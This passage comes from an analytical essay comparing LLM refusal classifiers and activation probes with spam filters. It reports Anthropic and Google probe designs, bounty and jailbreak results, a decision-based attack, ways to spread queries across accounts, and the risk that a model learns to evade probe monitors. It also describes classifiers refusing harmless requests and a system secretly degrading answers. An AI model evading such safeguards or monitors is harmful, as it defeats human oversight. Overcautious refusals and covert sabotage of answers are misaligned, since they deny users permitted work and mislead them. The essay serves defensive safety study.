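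The probe can instead average the scores in each run of 20 consecutive tokens and use the highest average. If the 20 harmful tokens are together, their window scores +5 and the probe blocks the request, however much harmless text comes before or after. Taking the maximum serves the same purpose as segment scoring did in spam filters. Averaging within a window also gives some protection against isolated mistakes. One token mistakenly scored at +5 among 19 at −1 gives an average of −0.7, and it takes four such tokens to push the average above 0.

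The price is that every window is another opportunity for a false positive. If each of 100 independent windows has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = 9.5%

To bring the overall rate back to 0.1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold until only one window in 100,000 raised a false alarm, and the higher threshold would miss more harmful passages. Overlapping windows and windows on the same subject are not independent, so the real increase is usually smaller than the formula gives, but it still grows with the length of the conversation.

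Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had noticed that averaging hid dangerous content in long inputs. They used a moving average, in which each token's new value is half its own score and half the previous value, and took the highest value reached. In the example, one token at +5 after a run at −1 would lift the moving average to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = 2, enough to trigger the probe by itself. (Their version converts scores to probabilities first, but it also gives recent tokens most of the weight.)

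Kramár and colleagues measured the trade-off on prompts about computer security and programming that filled most of Gemini's input limit. They had trained all the probes in this table only on shorter prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Highest moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Learned weights across the whole prompt | 87.88% | 0.0% |
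| Learned weights within 10-token windows, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The plain average missed nearly every attack, and the moving average caught nearly all of them but flagged more than one harmless prompt in eight. Combining short windows with learned weights, which make some tokens count more than others, avoided most of the missed attacks and most of the false alarms. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, or about 90,000 separate windows of 10 tokens. If those windows were independent, a false alarm rate of 1.23% per prompt would mean one false alarm in about 7 million windows.

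Using the whole conversation sometimes works better than using a short window. McKenzie and colleagues found that averages and learned weights over the whole conversation beat the maximum on most of their tests, because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. A window of 10 or 40 tokens can't catch a request whose parts are harmless separately, unless the model's activations at some later token represent those parts together.

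### Predictions from the spam record

The predictions below should come true if refusal triggers that read activations follow the course of spam filters. Each comes with a result that would count against it.

1. Harmless padding will keep working against probes that average their token scores, and will do much less against those that score short passages. However, no fixed list of innocent words should work as widely as in Lowd and Meek's tests. A tester could add the same words to many different harmful requests and record how often the score falls. If it nearly always falls by a similar amount, the probe is behaving like a word-counting filter.

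2. Attackers who can send test queries will do far better than those who can't, and will need fewer queries than the number of activations suggests. If reading activations changes the contest, a success against a probe should cost more queries than a success against an external classifier of similar accuracy, and should carry over to fewer other requests. The cost of repairs matters as well. Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, take from the history of cybersecurity the lesson that defenders can't stay ahead if new attacks need far fewer resources than new defences.

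3. A probe that nobody retrains will become less accurate as users' requests change, even without attackers. Retraining will fix the attacks in the new data and do less for others. Probes also have a source of drift that spam filters lacked, since their weights fit the activations of one particular model and a new version of that model may need a new probe. To separate these causes, an operator could keep both the model and the probe fixed and measure errors on newly labelled requests each month. Stable error rates over a year of determined attacks would contradict the prediction.

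4. False positives will fall mainly on people with good reasons to discuss dangerous subjects, like the medical practice whose mail is full of drug names. If a probe detects harmfulness and not merely the subject, nurses and security engineers should have about the same false positive rate as other users.

5. Limits on accounts will prevent more harm than further small gains in a probe's accuracy, as sender reputation did for mail. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt, who would probably succeed within 300 attempts, has only about a 10% chance per account if the operator closes each account after 10. Getting the original odds back takes 30 accounts. The prediction fails if new accounts are almost free, or if attackers do most of their searching on open models and need only a few attempts on the real one.

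## 2025 to 2026: Activation probes in deployment and under adaptive attack

In 2025 Anthropic introduced two external classifiers for Claude, one to check each request and one to check the answer. It called them Constitutional Classifiers because their training examples came from a "constitution", a written list of what Claude may and may not help with. They reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in Anthropic's tests from 86% to 4.4%, but they also required 23.7% more computation and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

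In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described the replacement, Constitutional Classifiers++, which checks every exchange with a probe first. Google DeepMind published its work on probes for Gemini the same month.

### How Constitutional Classifiers++ reaches a verdict

The system protects against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The published version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and works in three steps.

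1. While the model processes a request and writes its answer, a linear probe scores each token from the model's activations. A moving average smooths the scores.
2. If the smoothed score rises above a threshold, the system sends the exchange to an external classifier, which Anthropic made by retraining a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two raw scores and refuses if the result is too high:

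z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the refusal threshold is 0 and the external classifier gives an escalated exchange a score of −4, which is strong evidence that the exchange is harmless. If the probe's score is 2, the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and the answer continues. If the probe's score is 4, the combined score is 0.4 and the system refuses. Either score can therefore outweigh the other if it is strong enough.

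Anthropic tested the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scored exchanges without affecting what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges would have gone through.

In this design, an exchange that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the external classifier, so an attacker who evades the probe evades the whole system. The low threshold makes this harder, because a disguised request has to score lower on the probe than the top 5.5% of ordinary traffic.

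### Where the savings come from

The cost of a two-stage cascade per exchange is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first detector, c₂ the cost of the second, and e the share of traffic that the first one escalates. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier built a cascade from two external classifiers. The first cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of the traffic. If c₂ is 1, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and more than three-quarters of that goes on the first detector, which has to read everything.

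A probe reduces c₁ to almost zero. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per token in each layer, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small language model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. If a probe is the first stage and 5.5% of traffic is escalated, total compute falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a saving of about 40 times over running a single external classifier on every exchange, though part of that comes from newer models and better software. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

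The effect on refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original 2025 system's 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and two intermediate systems without a probe refused 0.038% and 0.036%, less than the system with one. These figures come from different periods and different Claude models, so small differences may mean little, but they provide no evidence that the probe itself reduced refusals.

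### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

The probe has to score an exchange while the model is still writing, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. If two training exchanges share an opening and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the opening, even though nothing in it is harmful.

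Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this. They first averaged the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not dominate:

z̄ₜ = (1/16) × (sum of w·h + b over tokens t − 15 to t)

They then gave each position in the exchange a weight that grows with its smoothed score:

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ⱼ), summed over all positions j

The training penalty for an exchange is the sum of the usual penalties at each position, each weighted by aₜ. For example, if an exchange has three positions with smoothed scores of −3, −2 and 3, the weights are 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991. If the exchange is labelled harmful, the total penalty is 0.07, compared with 1.74 if all positions counted equally, so the probe is barely penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is labelled harmless, the penalty is 3.02, compared with 1.07 under equal weighting, because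 nearly all the weight falls on the position where the probe raised a false alarm. This matches deployment, where a single alarm is enough to stop an answer.

They tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems, and set each detector to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Using both changes worked better than either alone, and averaging over much more or much less than 16 tokens worsened the results. A probe on all layers let through about 1.4% of the attacks, and probes on fewer layers let through more.

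The best probe outperformed the smaller of the two external classifiers and almost matched the larger. It also flagged harmless scientific questions more often, an early sign that some of its accuracy may come from recognising a question's subject.

As with the archived mail in the TREC spam tests, nobody had written these attacks to get past the detector being tested.

### Whether the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes

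The value of adding a probe to an external classifier depends on how closely their errors match. If each misses 2% of attacks, then 2% get past both when they miss exactly the same attacks, but only 0.04% do when their misses are independent.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which compares how two detectors order the same exchanges from least to most suspicious. The two external classifiers ranked the jailbreak attempts more similarly than the probe and the larger classifier did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two external classifiers, even though the smaller classifier takes far more compute to run than the probe. All the detectors were trained on the same kind of data, so different training examples can't explain the result.

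Some of the difference may come from model size rather than from reading activations, because the probe used the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, which is larger than either external classifier. The choice of attacks also matters. If testers wrote most of them against external classifiers, the successful attacks would be ones that those classifiers tend to miss, and any other kind of detector would appear to complement those classifiers. New attacks aimed at the probe could show whether the external classifier catches what the probe misses.

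### What the red-team results can establish

Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack four versions of its safeguards. Testers received eight questions about weapons and looked for a single technique that would make the model answer all of them. Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it made the model answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The maximum payment was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

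The last column of the table gives the number of vulnerabilities per million queries, with a 95% interval calculated from their counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) |
| One external classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) |
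| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) |
| Probe, then probe and external classifier together | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) |

The intervals assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that occur independently. For the system with a probe, the upper limit is the expected number of discoveries λ at which finding one or none would have a probability of only 2.5%:

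e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025

The upper limit is λ = 5.57, which divided by 0.198 million queries gives 28.1 per million. The lower limit is the λ at which the probability of finding at least one is 2.5%. That λ is 0.025, or about 0.1 per million.

The newest system's rate is a little over a quarter of the oldest one's, but their intervals overlap between 10 and 28 per million. Rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison helps. The two systems received 893,000 queries in total, 22% of which went to the newest. If both were equally easy to break, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would be found in the newest system, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck. With only one vulnerability found, the newest system would have needed about 560,000 queries for its interval to fall entirely below the oldest system's.

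The evidence for the probe in particular is even weaker. Testing found five vulnerabilities in the cascade of two external classifiers over 569,000 queries. At that rate, the expected number in 198,000 queries is about 1.7, so finding one is unsurprising.

There is slightly better evidence for judging the request and the answer together, as all three newer systems do. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in these systems over 993,000 queries. If the newer systems were as easy to break as the old one, there would be about a 4.5% chance that the old system had at least 13 of the 21 discoveries. The evidence is weaker than this figure suggests, because Anthropic changed the payments and half of the questions between campaigns, and the systems guarded different Claude models. One tester may also send thousands of related queries, so discoveries are less independent than the Poisson formula assumes.

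Testers in the programme spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system with a probe and found no universal jailbreak. The programme's testers also found none for the cascade of two external classifiers, but Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme did find one, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence about what a well-equipped attacker could do.

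In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed in October 2026, after Anthropic compared an automated system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers since April. An automated system can run many more of the repeated simulated attacks that Li and Vorobeychik proposed for spam filters, but developers must still fix the weaknesses it finds.

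Cunningham and colleagues also found that software bugs could let harmful requests through however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the complete system, not just the classifier, because a bug can stop the classifier from running.

### The price of a disguise

Spammers lost little by misspelling a word, but attackers who disguise a request to a language model can get much worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when they asked the questions plainly. Its accuracy fell to 32.3% and 49% with two disguises that testers had used against the old classifiers.

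Guessing among four choices would give 25%. The model scored 49 points above that without a disguise, 24 points above it with the milder disguise and 7 points above it with the harsher one. An attacker who used the harsher disguise would get past the classifiers, but the model answering them would have lost most of its scientific ability.

The milder disguise is the greater concern, because a technique that preserves half of the model's ability and always gets through is more useful to an attacker than a plain request that a classifier stops 95% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues think attackers could probably find disguises that preserve even more. Both disguises were meant for classifiers that read text, so the measurements don't show how much ability the model would lose under a disguise that changed its activations enough to fool a probe, which is the figure most important to the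 argument from understanding.

### Google's repair for long inputs

Google's probes look for requests for help with cyberattacks and, unlike Anthropic's, check only the user's input. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest, notes that both companies arrived at the same basic design, a low-compute probe in front of a language model, but that Google has the harder subject. A request to attack a server can look almost the same as a request to test its defences.

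Kramár and colleagues' attention probe failed on very long prompts, as their plain average did. It learns to give important tokens more weight, but it still missed 88% of long attacks.

Learned weights were not enough because a weight that is large enough for a short input can be too small for a much longer one. Suppose that a harmful token has a weight of 3,000 and a score of +5, and that each harmless token has a weight of 1 and a score of −1. Among 1,000 harmless tokens, the harmful token receives 75% of the total weight, and the weighted average is +3.5. Among 900,000 harmless tokens, it receives 0.3%, and the average falls to −0.98.

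The repair that Kramár and colleagues call MultiMax replaces the weighted average with a maximum:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation vector of token j after passing through a small neural network, and each vₕ is a learned list of weights called a head. The probe adds up the highest token score from each head. As with segment scoring in spam filters, adding harmless text can't lower the result.

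A probe trained and run this way missed 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. With 20 heads instead of 10, it flagged 82% of the harmless prompts. The researchers therefore chose the compromise described in the previous section for their later experiments, using learned weights within 10-token windows.

Kramár and colleagues could instead have trained a probe on long prompts. An attention probe trained this way missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit into the processors' memory. That expense matters because an operator facing attackers may have to retrain often. They also used AlphaEvolve, Google's system for improving programs automatically, to search for better designs, and it found one that performed about as well as theirs.

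### Accuracy, cost and adaptive attacks on the Gemini probes

To choose thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of error: 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks, and 2 for flagging harmless cybersecurity questions. In the earlier formula for blocking mail, c was the harm of a false positive relative to a false negative. These weights make c about 10 for ordinary prompts and 0.4 for harmless cybersecurity questions, which the researchers considered acceptable to block occasionally.

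The table compares three probes with two language models instructed to look for harmful requests. The "rewritten attacks" are requests that another language model reworded to get past safeguards.

| Detector | Harmless coding prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
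| Plain-average probe | 1.1% | 11.4% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe run with MultiMax | 1.9% | 17.5% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 10.6% | 33.9% |

The chosen probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than either language model but about twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attention probe run with MultiMax wrongly flagged 44% of long harmless prompts, though it otherwise seems to solve both problems. The chosen probe was also nearly ten times as likely to flag a harmless security question as a harmless coding prompt. People who work in security would therefore encounter most of its false positives, as the history of spam filtering would lead us to expect.

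When the chosen probe sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone. Such a cascade could outperform Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty is large enough that different test data could change the ranking of most of these methods.

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and they cite recent work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Their test was mild by the standards of the spam literature. They used an attacker that rewrote each prompt once, after finding that improving it through repeated feedback worked no better. The resulting attacks were written without any information from the probe they were meant to evade, and more than four in ten still got past it.

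### An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "allowed"

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against two deployed systems. The attack's only feedback was whether the safeguard blocked each input. It took about 660,000 queries and $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and 800,000 queries and $210 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

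These totals are of the same order as those in the spam research, where Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer with a full dictionary needed a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but decision-based attacks were still feasible after twenty years of better classifiers. An attacker can also reuse a universal jailbreak for every question it works on, as a spammer could reuse a list of innocent words for every mailbox behind the same filter.

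The few hundred dollars covered only the queries. UK AISI spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it even with help. Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed specific countermeasures.

Neither target appears to have read activations. UK AISI describes both as separate models that monitor interactions, which makes them external classifiers, and doesn't mention probes. It also reports one fully successful technique found in more than 3,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's system. That matches the original Constitutional Classifiers, for which Anthropic reports one universal jailbreak, rather than the newer system, whose bounty programme reported none after about 1,700 hours.

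The attack could in principle work against a probe too, because a system with a probe also reveals to an outsider whether it has blocked an input. If it needed ten million queries against a probe of similar accuracy, reading activations would have made the attack considerably harder, but if it needed only 700,000, the probe would mainly have reduced the compute needed to run the safeguard.

UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans, and it acknowledges that repeated flags would probably have got ordinary accounts closed. An attacker without the exemption would have had to keep obtaining new accounts during the search. The result therefore describes an attacker with unlimited attempts and no penalty for failure, as the query theorems assume.

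### Looking across many requests

A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately treats the 600,000th test query the same as the first. UK AISI concluded that improving such classifiers might not be enough and recommended batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many requests. An operator could count refusals per account, look for long series of nearly identical inputs, or compare the activity of accounts that seem linked.

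Suppose a system refuses 0.05% of ordinary users' requests, and the operator reviews any account with five or more refusals in its last 1,000 requests. An ordinary user averages 0.5 refusals per 1,000 requests, and if refusals occur independently, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 5,800. An attacker who is refused half the time reaches five refusals after about ten requests. Counting refusals therefore separates attackers from ordinary users far better than any single decision by the same classifier could.

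The same rule makes a long search expensive. If half of 660,000 queries are refused and the attacker abandons each account after four refusals, the search takes 82,500 accounts. Even at ten cents each, they would cost $8,250, or 25 times as much as the queries. The actual price would depend on how hard the operator makes it to open an account.

A probe could help with this kind of monitoring because it gives the operator a score for every exchange, including those the system allows, while the attacker learns only the verdict. An account whose inputs repeatedly score just below the threshold would stand out even if few of them were refused. Gmail similarly uses its classifier's verdicts to calculate a sender's reputation.

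The history of spam makes the limits of batch-level monitoring easy to foresee. Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, slow them down, or do part of the search on an open model, where the operator can't see it. Once a universal jailbreak exists, anyone who obtains a copy can use it with hardly any refusals, so later users will not produce the pattern of refusals that exposed its inventor. Someone who needs only one harmful answer may get it before the monitor has collected enough evidence to act.

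False positives also accumulate. If the system refuses 2% of a biosecurity researcher's harmless requests, the researcher can expect 20 refusals per 1,000 of them and will almost certainly exceed the limit of five. A ban does more harm than a refused request because it removes access to everything else. The operator could allow verified professionals more refusals, but their accounts would then be more valuable to steal, as trusted business accounts already are to phishers.

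### Probes that monitor the model itself

By the end of 2026, AI companies were also using probes internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes form the lowest layer. Above them are a model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, further automated investigation and finally human staff. The system is meant to catch models that act without authorisation, rather than users who ask for harmful help.

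In this case the adversary is the model being trained. A spammer or a jailbreaker has to discover from outside what a detector misses, but if training rewards a model for avoiding alarms, its weights may change so that it produces activations the probe misses. According to the January research digest, neither Anthropic's nor Google's paper addresses this possibility. OpenAI treats it as a separate problem, which is how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they are doing.

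Interest in activations has grown because monitors are becoming less able to rely on the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

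## June to November 2026: False positives and visible refusals in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one new model under two names. It released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of organisations that defend important software, and Claude Fable 5 to the general public. Fable 5 had extra classifiers because the model was good enough at hacking and biology research to give attackers serious help.

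When these classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or flagged possible distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Distillation means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. Anthropic reported that this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also said at launch that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

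The cybersecurity trigger reads activations. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to an external classifier, and their combined results determine whether an exchange is blocked. This is the design of Constitutional Classifiers++. In a test of undisguised attempts to write software exploits, it flagged 407 of 410, after 27 turns on average.

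Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the biology classifiers as smaller automated AI systems and doesn't mention activations, so the classifiers' record is evidence about refusal triggers in general rather than about those that read a model's internal state. Even for cybersecurity, where the system includes a probe, Anthropic's figures combine the probe's mistakes with the external classifier's.

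### Harmless requests that triggered the classifiers

Complaints began on the first day. *Fable 5's Secret Sabotage* (2026), a critical commentary, describes a developer who typed "hi" into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had the conversation fall back to Opus 4.8. Several other users reproduced the fault. An immunology professor found that the word "cancer" triggered the biology classifier, and a botanist couldn't get help with photosynthesis calculations. Silicon Canals reported that Fable 5 couldn't explain prions, misfolded proteins that cause disease, without falling back. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

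The greeting had nothing to do with any restricted subject, so that fallback was an error. The biology fallbacks resulted mostly from policy, because Anthropic chose to block almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. A more accurate classifier would have helped the developer who typed "hi", but it would have kept blocking the botanist until Anthropic changed that policy.

Anthropic's reason was that a narrower biology classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and users outside biology would have had to wait for the model. Anthropic also argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal. A fallback reduces the harm of a false positive, as a junk folder does for email, but biologists still couldn't use the new model for their own work.

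### Why most refusals fall on harmless requests

Harmful requests are probably so rare that even an accurate trigger will mostly refuse harmless ones. Anthropic's earlier weapons classifiers would have refused 0.05% of real traffic, which is 500 refusals in a million exchanges. If only 10 of the million are harmful, at most 10 of the refusals can be correct, and the share that falls on harmless exchanges is at least

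(500 − 10) / 500 = 98%

If the system catches only five of the ten, the share rises to 99%.

Email is the opposite case. When most mail is spam, nearly everything a good filter blocks really is spam.

The figure of ten harmful exchanges per million is an assumption, and a service under heavy attack would see more. But a refusal rate of 0.05% produces 500 refusals per million exchanges, so at least 250 exchanges per million would have to be harmful for half of the refusals to be correct. With only ten harmful exchanges, the system would have to catch all ten and refuse no more than 20 exchanges in total, instead of 500, to reach that level.

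Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects and triggered far more often. Suppose that 4% of a million sessions included a fallback. Even if 1,000 of those 40,000 sessions were harmful, the other 97.5% would be harmless. This helps explain why users found the safeguards absurd while Anthropic considered them necessary.

### Hidden limits on AI development

The original system card also described a restriction that users would not see. If the system detected a request about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, Fable 5 would still answer, but the system would make the answer less useful. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would help other companies build powerful AI systems faster, without comparable safeguards.

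The original passage, which Willison (2026) preserved on his blog, lists three ways of doing this: changing the prompt, adding a "steering vector" to the model's activations, and making small changes to its weights. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic and said that they would not affect the vast majority of coding work.

Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while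 sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared the limits would affect people developing AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues more broadly that publishing the behaviour a company trains a model to have is no guarantee to users if another component can degrade the model's answers later. Forethought wants companies to make commitments about that stage too.

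Secrecy also affects far more people than the 300 in a million whose answers are worse. A user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or the system held something back, so anyone who works near the restricted subject has reason to doubt every answer. Users can't report false positives they can't see, so the developer loses those corrections. Honest senders had the same problem when spam filters silently discarded their email.

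By 10 June Anthropic had agreed to make the limits visible. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), it said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, and that this takes time. Invisible ones can target requests more narrowly, so Anthropic could release them quickly and with very few false positives.

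The spam research supports that reasoning. A visible fallback shows an attacker whether each request was blocked, which is the information decision-based attacks rely on. If the fallback is hidden, the attacker sees only a weaker answer and has to guess whether the classifier fired. To withstand decision-based attacks, a classifier has to catch many variations on each harmful request, and some harmless requests will resemble those variations.

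Anthropic nevertheless called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised, saying users should know which safeguards are in place and why. Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the company warned users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction. In an update to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert praised the quick correction but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust.

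### The export-control order of 12 June

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and obtained several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described the vulnerabilities the company had reviewed as minor and already known, and argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, AI companies could release almost nothing new.

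According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), later tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit code.

The government's complaint was partly about Anthropic's conduct. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the reported weakness and said that it had damaged the government's trust. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) made the simpler criticism that Fable 5 was supposed to be the safe version, yet someone had bypassed its restrictions within days.

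Anthropic's comparison with other models is good evidence that this particular output gave attackers little they couldn't already get. It doesn't show how much further someone could have taken the bypass. The tests before launch give some idea of how well the safeguards held up:

- The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about cyberattacks within a few hours and, after about two more days, some steps of longer attacks, but it could not reliably complete them.
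- Participants in a public bounty made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each limited to one task, though they could not automate their attempts.
- Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about five days trying to apply the Institute's automated Boundary Point attack and found no universal jailbreak.

The last result is relevant to whether that attack would also work against a system with a probe, a question from the previous section. Trajectory Labs mostly tested Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. But five days is far less time than others had needed to develop or reproduce the attack, so the failure is only weak evidence that probes resist it.

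### The retrained classifier

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't say how many more. According to the company, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

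The Commerce Department lifted the controls, and users began to regain access on 1 July, 19 days after the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

Lowd and Meek's spam filters also recovered after training on the attack, but they didn't lose accuracy on ordinary mail. Cybersecurity is probably harder because a programmer looking for a bug and an attacker looking for a way in may ask for exactly the same thing, while few legitimate emails look like a padded advertisement. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique that Anthropic trained against. Jorgensen and colleagues pointed out the same limit for retrained spam filters.

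### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The formula for blocking mail shows why an operator might do this. It sets the threshold at c / (1 + c), where c is again the relative harm of a false positive. If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, c is 1/99 and the threshold falls to 1%. The safety margin then includes every request with a probability of harm between 1% and 50%.

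The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A 1% threshold is −4.6 in log-odds. Suppose a disguise lowers the score of any request by 2.

| Request | Probability of harm | Score | Score with disguise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging a program | 5% | −2.9 | −4.9 | Allowed |
| Searching for vulnerabilities | 50% | 0 | −2.0 | Blocked |
| Building a chain of exploits | 95% | 2.9 | 0.9 | Blocked |

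The disguise works only for a request that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and put all reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 in this category. To get the most dangerous request through, an attacker would have to lower its score by 7.5, compared with 2.9 if the threshold were 50%. However, real disguises don't lower every score equally, so one that works very well on a single dangerous request could still get it through.

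The margin complicates the meaning of "false positive". After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a list that sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. Anthropic intends to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (attacking a client's systems with permission to find weaknesses). It also blocks many "low-risk" requests as part of the margin. It regards any block as a mistake only in the fourth group, which includes debugging and installing security updates. Blocking a penetration tester who has a lawful contract therefore doesn't count as a false positive, although the tester would see it as a refusal of legitimate work.

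### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

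- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth, or how many different targets or tasks it works on
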